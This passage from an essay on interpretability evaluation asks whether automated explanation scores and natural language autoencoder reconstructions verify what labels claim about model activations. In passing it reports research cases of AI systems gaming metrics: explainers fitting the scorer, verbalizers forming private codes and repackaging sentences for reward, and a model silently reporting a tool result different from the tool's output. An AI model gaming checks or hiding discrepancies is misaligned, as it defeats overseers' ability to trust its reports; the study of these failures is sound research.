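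The open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The result is weaker than it looks, because using the recorded activations to choose the single best position for each feature did about as well. Even so, two quite different scorers did much better with the right label than with the wrong one, which is hard to explain unless many of the labels contain information about where features are active.

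By contrast, Chen trained a small model to predict activations from labels and the cropped passages on Neuronpedia. It scored 0.526 on features it had not seen in training, while the same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The fully trained model's score fell to 0.193 on the natural passages. A team that trains its own scorer on such data could get one that predicts activations mostly without using the explanations.

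However, shuffling is a weak test of a label's accuracy, because a label taken at random from another feature will usually be about something unrelated. The labels "the word 'stop'" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would both easily outscore a label about hyperlinks, even though at most one of them is right.

### Labels that are nearly right

OpenAI's researchers had noticed this problem by 2023. They found a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become rarer and more specific. A rare feature is inactive in almost any random text, and a label that is slightly too broad still predicts this correctly.

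Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give a simple calculation. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test set for a neuron had five passages with strong activations and five random ones. If a share $p$ of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

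$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p .$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test will miss the mistake 99.5% of the time. The label will almost certainly get a perfect score if the scorer applies it correctly, even though half of what it covers is wrong.

Huang and colleagues therefore took 300 of OpenAI's explanations that had scored 0.8 or more and tested them on sentences chosen to expose errors. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the explanation. The neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. Among these 300, an explanation's original score had a correlation of −0.1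 with its accuracy on the new test, so the score did not separate better from worse explanations within this high-scoring group. This doesn't show that the score is uninformative in general, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range hides most correlations.

One could object that this test also relies on a language model. However, the researchers read the sentences themselves and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes concerned spelling, so they used a short program instead of the model to decide which words fitted explanations about spelling.

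Later work found the same weakness in labels for autoencoder features. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) selected sentences that closely resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature. These refuted explanations more effectively than the usual test sentences. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's label described a feature as web development instructions. Texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature, because it responded to terms from one programming language, Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases show that a wrong label can be plausible, but not how common such errors are, because the paper uses them to promote its own explainer.

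Training an explainer to get high scores may make this worse. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined labels from an explainer trained on high-scoring explanations. They compared the 10% of features with the best simulation scores to the average. Texts written from the top labels were only slightly better at activating the features, and the features were more likely to respond strongly to things the labels left out. They think the explainer had learned what simulation rewards and neglected the rest. Their own measures use GPT-4o mini to judge which passages fit a label, so these measures also depend on how a language model interprets text.

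Purely random passages would not solve the problem, because a rare feature may be inactive in all of them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds both to Socrates and to Los Angeles. If the test set mentions neither, a scorer that always predicts "inactive" is right every time, whatever the label says. The test has to include texts where the label might fail, and someone has to think of them. An explainer that missed a pattern is unlikely to think of the texts that would reveal it.

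### A different draw of passages

If two research groups test the same label on different random samples of the same corpus and get very different scores, neither score is good evidence about that label.

Researchers often use explanation scores to decide which autoencoder is better. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these scores depend on other choices. They tested three types of autoencoder on each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the corpus, the random draw of active passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, for every scoring method and both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

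To see whether individual features kept their scores, the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score from test to test. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and values below 0.5 usually count as poor. On Pythia, across random draws, the ICC was about −0.02 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there are no lasting differences to find.) For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would produce.

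Averages over many features were steadier. Across four corpora, including Wikipedia and computer code, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. So the loop may be more useful for judging an explainer's general performance than for helping Nina decide whether to rely on a particular label. A steady average can also be consistently wrong, for example if the marks give away the answer in every draw. Van der Ben and colleagues say that they tested whether scores are consistent, not whether the scores measure what people want them to measure.

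Noise in the scores does more harm when a team searches thousands of features and reports the labels with the highest scores, because some of those labels will have scored well by chance. The team could remove much of this effect by scoring the chosen labels again on a new sample, without using another explainer or scorer.

### How the scorer reads the words

Van der Ben and colleagues also reworded each explanation without changing its meaning. Simulation scores barely changed (ICCs of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus), but fuzzing scores changed a lot (0.24 and 0.27). A fuzzing score therefore depends partly on how the scorer responds to particular phrases, and a person reading the same explanation may understand it differently.

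Many labels are vague enough to allow this. Huang and colleagues point out that one of OpenAI's explanations, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", might or might not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and the related items in "mentions of pizza and related food items" could be Italian food or pizza toppings. The scorer can't ask what the explainer meant, as a human listener could, so it settles on an interpretation. The score measures how well that interpretation matches the recorded activations, but doesn't show which interpretation the scorer used.

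If the explainer and scorer are the same model, they may share habits of interpretation that a human reader lacks. Suppose a model always writes "specifically" when it means "only". A copy of the model will read the label correctly, predict the activations and produce a high score. A human may read the same label more broadly and form a false belief about what causes the activations. The high score therefore shows that the label informs the scorer, but not that it informs a human reader.

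In the extreme case, an explanation could carry information in a form that only language models understand. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI considered this possibility and checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring explanations. That is evidence against it, but people could prefer an explanation for its clarity and still misjudge which cases it covers.

*DECODE* (2026) uses Llama both to write explanations and to score them, and acknowledges that a model might favour its own work. The paper argues that yes-or-no classification reduces this bias compared with an open-ended judgement of quality. That seems right, since approving of a label doesn't help the scorer guess where the feature was active. But classification doesn't remove the problem of shared interpretation, because reading a label the same way as the explainer would help the scorer guess correctly.

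Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test whether features are interpretable without using written explanations. They show a judge five passages with some tokens marked. The feature is active on four of them, and the judge has to find the fifth. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features of a small model and were right 65% of the time, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took it, and its accuracy on each feature had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. This checks the language model against people doing the same task, although only a few people did it.

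This method can't show that an explainer is reliable, because it doesn't use one, but it can help work out why an explanation scored badly. The feature may have no pattern, the explainer may have missed it, or the scorer may have misapplied a good label. If people can find the odd passage easily, the feature probably does have a pattern and the fault lies with the explainer or the scorer. However, Chen's results suggest that a judge might sometimes choose the odd passage without having understood the other four, because the program marks random tokens in it and the marks look arbitrary.

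### From predicting activity to saying what a feature does

Even if a label passes all these tests, and people and models can both use it to predict exactly where a feature is active, this does not establish that the subject model uses the feature to represent what the label describes. When OpenAI released its explanations, it gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might track the number of sentences. "Active on full stops" predicts its activity equally well in both cases. OpenAI also warned that its explanations describe correlations, and so might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

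Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how well a high score indicates what a model has learned. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers. The resulting models had learned nothing about language, except in one version that kept the trained model's initial list of numbers for each token. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the random models, had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score 100 features from each autoencoder, and compared the results.

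The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, while the random versions scored somewhat lower on the smallest. The researchers also ran a control in which each token received new random numbers every time it appeared, so the model never received the same input for the same word twice. Scores then fell to roughly chance, so the test alone didn't produce the random models' scores.

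A random network can still pass on the identity of a word. If "small" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, then some direction inside it will respond to "small", and an autoencoder can find that direction. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the random models it was mostly concentrated on one token or a few, while in the trained models it became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if those layers combined words into more abstract concepts. The average fuzzing score did not show this difference.

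The researchers don't conclude that features of trained models are meaningless, and the result doesn't support that conclusion. If a feature of a random network is labeled "active on the word 'small'" and is active on that word, the label is true and deserves its score. But it would be false to conclude that the network had learned a concept of size. The explainer sometimes encouraged such conclusions. One feature of a random model was active on "Stark" in all three of its printed examples, including "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. This description might look less odd with a wider set of examples, but the explainer had clearly added a meaning that a random network could not have learned.

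The recorded activations test only the part of the label that predicts where the feature is active. The label usually contains more than that, because an explainer trained on human writing tends to describe a pattern in terms of topics, intentions and ideas. When Nina sees a high score, she may apply it to the whole label, including the parts that made no difference to the scorer's predictions. Her only source for those parts is the explainer, so this is where unexamined trust in the explainer is most likely to return.

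Huang and colleagues tested one such further claim, that the subject model uses a neuron in the way its explanation suggests. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its value during this sentence with its value during "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, and changed groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept. Except for numbers, changing these neurons had no more effect than changing randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their recorded activations matched the relevant words had much more effect, so the test could detect neurons that the model used. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron altered the answer as predicted, although the reason may lie as much in the neurons as in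 GPT-4's explanations of them.

### What does a high score support?

If the test items don't give away the answer and shuffled labels score poorly, a high score is good evidence that the label contains information about where the feature is active and that the scorer can use this information. This evidence applies only to texts like those in the test, and it doesn't depend on trusting the explainer.

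The evidence that a label is exactly right is much weaker. Suppose, again only for illustration, that Nina assigns probability 0.5 to a label being correct, 0.4 to it being too broad and 0.1 to it having nothing to do with the feature. On an ordinary test, a correct label might score highly with probability 0.8, one that is too broad with probability 0.7 and an irrelevant one with probability 0.02.

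| Illustrative probabilities | Correct | Too broad | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After a high score on ordinary texts | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| After a high score on texts chosen to expose broad labels | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The high score on ordinary texts almost rules out an irrelevant label, but raises her confidence in the exact label only from 0.50 to 0.59. The last row shows the result if the test had instead used texts such as "bus stop", on which an overly broad label had only a 0.1 chance of scoring highly. The recorded activations are equally independent of the explainer in both tests. The second test provides better evidence only because someone chose texts on which the exact label and the overly broad one predict different activations.

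The same holds for the explainer as a whole. If Nina picks features at random and most of their labels score highly, she can become more confident that the explainer usually identifies roughly what features respond to, even if she didn't trust it beforehand. The scores give her much less reason to trust it on fine distinctions, and no reason to believe what it adds about the subject model's concepts or purposes. The label "active on full stops" would score the same 0.9 whether the model used the neuron to count sentences or to prepare for a capital letter.

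## Does rebuilding an activation from a description verify the description?

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor, appear to set a harder test than predicting where a feature is active, because the description has to be enough to rebuild a whole activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, Anthropic reasons that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Its researchers therefore count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

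### How the two models learn

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually take activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the subject model. A language model receives each word of its prompt as a list of numbers, so the researchers can put an activation in place of one word in the verbalizer's prompt and ask the verbalizer to describe it. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activations came from. It reads the description and converts its own final activation into a guess at the original.

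The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the subject model, but a model that has never received an activation in place of a word produces nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore begin with a "warm start". They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the subject model's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Opus 4.5 receives only the text, not the activation, yet the researchers ask it what the subject model must be "thinking about". They admit that this "leads the witness" and introduces biases, which they did not study carefully.

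The two models then train together without summaries. If $h$ is an activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it and $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess, the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors, and a penalty keeps its writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

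The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed the average would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

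### What a small error shows

This score is not circular in the way Roxanne's readings were, because the activation comes from the subject model, neither of the other two models can change it, and Nina can measure the distance without trusting either of them. It also differs from the self-verification of Raymond's islander. The verbalizer began as a copy of the subject model, but the score doesn't depend on anything the verbalizer reports about itself.

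The weak step is inferring what the words mean from the score. In the explain-and-score loop, the scorer reads a label more or less as ordinary English, so if its predictions are right, the label is probably informative when read that way. But the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's descriptions paired with the activations they came from, so it can learn which activation usually goes with a phrase, regardless of the phrase's ordinary meaning.

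Suppose a verbalizer and reconstructor work well together, and someone changes the verbalizer so that it swaps the words "forest" and "market" in its descriptions. They also change the reconstructor so that it treats each word as it used to treat the other. Every rebuilt activation is the same as before, so the loss is the same, but the descriptions of forests and markets are now false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares the two models to the players in David Lewis's signalling games, where a signal means whatever the sender and receiver have settled on.

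Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that nothing in the loss requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They credit the warm start and the style penalty with keeping the descriptions in plain English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text even as the FVE rose. So the verbalizer's words keep their usual meanings largely because of summaries written by a model that never received the activations.

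A small reconstruction error shows that the description is enough for this particular reconstructor to recover the activation. It doesn't show that its sentences are true. Small errors could still correlate with true descriptions in practice, if true sentences were usually the ones that helped the reconstructor.

### Invented details

A description often contains false claims even when the activation can be rebuilt from it. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, the description of a couplet about a rabbit includes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but the couplet contains nothing like it. Researchers call such fluent inventions confabulations. Some are easy to catch by comparing the description with the text. Anthropic acknowledges that the same problem could affect claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.

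To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and judge each one. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

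When the researchers compared claims with the text, those that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Looking for repeated claims is a consistency test, and like Nina's it can't detect an error that the verbalizer repeats. But the researchers have evidence that repetition goes with truth for claims about the text, and Nina had no such evidence about her explainer. The researchers have none for claims about what the subject model intends or believes.

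They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy for the reconstructor to be more than a weak check on any single claim. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat throughout training, though one might expect it to fall if true claims help more.

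### How many claims does the reconstruction need?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims contribute, using a verbalizer and reconstructor that Anthropic had released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto's score compares the directions of the original and rebuilt activations:

$$s(z)=\frac{\cos(\hat h(z),h)-c}{1-c},$$

where cos is 1 for two activations pointing the same way, and $c$ is its average value when the rebuilt activation is compared with one from the wrong place. A score of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The released pair averaged 0.84.

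A language model then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the description alone. Dingeto measured the drop in the score, $s(z)-s(z')$, where $z'$ is the edited description. A claim counts as "grounded" if the drop exceeds a threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims, 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. A different editing model often rewrote the surrounding words as well, which made about seven times as many claims appear grounded.

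These percentages are lower bounds because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the reconstruction revealed that topic only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5% rather than 2.1%, which is still small.

The score seems to come from the passage's general subject. It kept 89% of its value when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions, but only 4% when the content words were masked. Many of the details may not be in the activation at all. Dingeto trained linear decoders to read facts directly from single activations, and they recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the gist. A verbalizer that has learned from detailed summaries will still write details when the activation doesn't contain any, and those details are unlikely to lower the score much.

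Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion by using a reconstructor to choose between rival descriptions. The method picks the description whose rebuilt activation is closer to the real activation. It picked the verbalizer's own description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a copy with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it picked the verbalizer's description only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

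Even if the 60.2% is accurate, it provides little evidence. Suppose Nina thinks "trademark" and "copyright" equally likely before she consults the reconstructor. A win for "trademark" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so her confidence should rise from 0.50 to 0.60. The 60.2% may also slightly understate the reconstructor's accuracy, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's own version is true. If the original claim was a confabulation, both versions were false and the reconstructor could not have chosen correctly.

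### Private codes

In Dingeto's first experiment, most specific claims made no difference to the score. In the second, the reconstruction depended on false claims.

Dingeto trained small language models on short stories built from a template, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the story had mentioned the first three but before it reached the last two. This made it possible to know exactly what was true and what the activation could contain. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's description scored 0.94, yet it was mostly wrong:

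| Claim in the description | In the story | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle (not yet mentioned) | 0.14 |
| shell | bead (not yet mentioned) | 0.00 |

The reconstructor hardly used the one true claim and relied on three false ones. It had presumably learned that this verbalizer writes "market" and "mirror" for activations of a certain kind. Dingeto calls this a private code and found one in all five runs of the standard training method, though nobody had rewarded the models for hiding anything. The activation couldn't contain Mia's later activity, so the word "paint" must have carried some other information.

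To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on the verbalizer's outputs. For the parts of the description that carried a code, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims that had mattered before still did, which would not have happened if the new reconstructor had simply been worse. A second independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave almost the same result.

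It is less clear whether full-sized pairs develop such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. Denamganaï used a model that took no part in the pair's training to reword the descriptions. This worsened the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting a description of another conversation would have. These results make it unlikely that the pairs rely on odd spellings or word order.

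Paraphrasing might not break a code like Mia's, however. "Mia was at the market" and "the market is where Mia was" make the same false claim, and the reconstructor could use either sentence. Only swapping in a different reconstructor would distinguish such a code from ordinary description. But so few specific claims seem to matter in the released Qwen pair that a code made of false details probably couldn't carry much information there.

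Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but an independent count of grounded claims did not, because the verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences. Training the subject model to keep certain facts easy to read from its activations did work. New verbalizers then reported those facts correctly in nearly every story, and no codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a real but small language model, the share of true words among those checked rose from 0.06 to about 0.44. This remedy has to be part of the subject model's training and covers only facts someone has chosen in advance.

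### More accurate reconstructions, less reliable text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that it rose when they repeated the training method on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. At successive points in training, a judge model split the descriptions into claims and checked them against the source text, and another judge counted writing defects such as unclear or contradictory sentences. They combined the two measures in one index, which rose along with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

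Two quantities that both rise during training can easily be highly correlated, and Lek and colleagues do not settle whether better reconstruction must increase confabulation. But their results rule out using a higher FVE as a sign that the claims have become more accurate. They also report that earlier work found that pairs with different warm starts can reach similar reconstruction accuracy even though their descriptions differ in plausibility.

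In the four pairs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source. One passage in the study gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen description gave three other names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the surnames look a little like the real one, so they may have helped the reconstructor despite being wrong.

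The percentages may overstate the problem somewhat. The judge sees only the source text, so it could mark as unsupported a correct claim about what the subject model was about to write. The descriptions also contained a lot of real information. Given only a description from one of the released pairs, a model could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. During training, the descriptions became both more informative and less trustworthy.

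Lek and colleagues also show that the loss can fail to reward a true statement. They scale activations to length 1, so if $u$ is the reconstructor's guess, the squared error is $2-2\,h\cdot u$. Let $\mu$ be the average of all the activations that a description leaves possible. The smallest average error the reconstructor can achieve is then

$$2-2\lVert\mu\rVert .$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. With no description, the average is zero and the lowest achievable error is 2. The true description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the lowest achievable error is still 2 and giving that description doesn't improve the verbalizer's result.

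Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps. On all three models, the descriptions stayed about as informative as before, with fewer unsupported claims and writing defects. For Gemma, for example, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% to 61%, so most claims still failed the check.

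*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) removes the co-trained reconstructor. Its verbalizer tries to recover the source text, and a separate model answers questions from the verbalizer's output without access to the source text or the activation. This second model doesn't change during training, so it can't learn a private code, though the verbalizer can still learn to exploit its tendencies. The method recovered more gist and detail than earlier ones. However, Qwen3-32B both provided the training rewards and judged the main results, so part of the gain could come from fitting that judge.

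### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A true description may also reveal less about the subject model than it appears to. If a passage mentions Japan and the verbalizer writes "yen", the subject model may have been representing the currency, or the verbalizer may have recovered the word "Japan" from the activation and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "privileged information" to mean information that people can get only by looking inside a model. They tested two older methods, not natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's prompt without training the model further, while LIT trains a model to answer questions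 about activations.

They first gave the questions to an ordinary model that saw the input text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this model answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38%. With Ministral 8B, it beat both methods. They also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text did about as well as LIT on most tasks. So good results on these questions don't show that a method reveals anything beyond the input.

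The researchers then invented people, along with their countries, foods and games, and taught these facts only to the subject model. Both methods got every question wrong. In another version, the countries and foods were real, but the researchers shuffled them so that a person's favourite food no longer fitted the associations of their name. The verbalizers' answers matched the original associations better than they matched the facts the subject model had learned.

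They also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the subject model. The verbalizer still produced the right answer in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the question and the method. Some of these answers could have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. The activations came from the first half of the network and might not have contained the facts, which could also explain the zero scores. Even so, the results with the shuffled facts are strong evidence that a verbalizer can report what it expects instead of what the subject model has learned.

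Natural language autoencoders may handle this better, because they are trained to improve a reconstruction score. But their verbalizers begin as copies of the subject model and share its knowledge. Even when a description is correct, it is hard to tell whether it came from the activation or from that shared knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used tasks such as inferring a user's occupation from context to measure how informative their descriptions were, and results improved with training. They acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all these tasks.

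### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Even a correct description may leave out what the activation does, which people most want to know. Šekrst and Geld (2026) base their objection on this gap in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description with two parts: that the state responds to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the state, and the second characterises it by giving it a role.

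If the first part of the description already tells the reconstructor which activation to rebuild, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score much. An experimenter could tell these versions apart by altering the activation and observing the subject model's output, since only the original predicts that the model will deliver bad news more bluntly. The reconstruction score depends on which activation the reconstructor produces from the description, not on whether the prediction is true.

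Šekrst and Geld support the distinction with examples from philosophy. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin, the state capital. Saul Kripke pointed out that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning, as a particular stick in Paris once fixed the length of a metre. Šekrst and Geld also appeal to Nozick's sensitivity condition. Someone who believes a characterisation because of its score would probably still believe it if it were false, because the false version would have scored about as well.

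This argument could also explain the deletion experiment. False claims that were close to the topic mattered more to the score than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measured closeness rather than truth. On this account, true claims matter most because they are usually the closest. The experiment also provides no evidence about how the reconstructor treats characterisations, because all the claims in it were about the input text.

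Šekrst and Geld go slightly too far when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to characterisation. They grant elsewhere that characterising words can change the reconstruction. If an activation encodes a plan, mentioning the plan may help the reconstructor, and the score would then be some evidence for the plan. But nobody has measured how much the mention helps, and the results for ordinary factual claims suggest that it would not help much.

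The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, $\Delta$, between the two rebuilt activations. Then they added it to the subject model's activation at that one token:

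$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, lines ending in "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The procedure worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd or broken. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

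This test could have failed, and its result comes from the subject model's own output, so it is much better evidence than the reconstruction score. It shows that the reconstructor connects the word "mouse" with a direction that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan to write "rabbit", because a strong push towards "mouse" might have changed the ending even without such a plan.

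The researchers recognised that the edit might simply promote the word "mouse", so they tried a case where the edit didn't contain the answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally represent the instructions or be a tendency towards certain answers, since the edit would affect either in the same way. The model's behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

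### Using descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means, rather than asking anyone to trust a description because of its score. A source of hypotheses can be useful even if most of them are wrong.

One of their cases began when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the one obvious cue in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that its training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. They later found such data, so accepting this conclusion doesn't require trusting the verbalizer.

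In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature inside a model contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model called the tool, and they influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. Attribution graphs also depend on feature labels, but a label like "ends in 91" is easy to test.

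These cases show that the descriptions can lead researchers to true hypotheses, but not how often they do. Anthropic similarly advises in its announcement reading the descriptions for themes and confirming a finding independently before fully trusting it.

Šekrst and Geld think testing descriptions independently is good advice, but hardest to follow in the cases that matter most. Researchers can check why a model replied in Russian, but they can't directly observe whether it believes it is being tested or is hiding a goal. Without an independent test, even a fluent description of such a belief or goal is still only a hypothesis.

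They propose that researchers test a sample of characterisations by altering the subject model and observing its behaviour, testing more when a mistake would do more harm. Researchers would report the identifying and characterising parts of a description separately. They would also publish the error rate for claims that people can check, and treat it as the minimum error rate for claims that people can't check. For the most reliable of the four released pairs, that rate was 76%. If Nina read in one of that pair's descriptions that the model was softening bad news, she would initially give the claim at most about a one-in-four chance of being true, however accurately the description rebuilt the activation.

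## Can a model's judgement certify another model's interpretability work?

Testing descriptions one at a time is slow, and researchers increasingly give this work to models as well. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) argues that models such as Claude and Gemini can already do interpretability research when instructed, so the bottleneck has moved from running these agents to reviewing and trusting them. Tan's proposed reviewer is also an agent, which checks whether the research followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings generalize. A research agent that made the same mistake every time could pass the first two checks.

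The explain-and-score loop checks explanations against activations recorded from the subject model. Reviewers of a whole research project often have no such direct evidence, so they compare the work with an earlier publication, another model's labels or a judge model's opinion.
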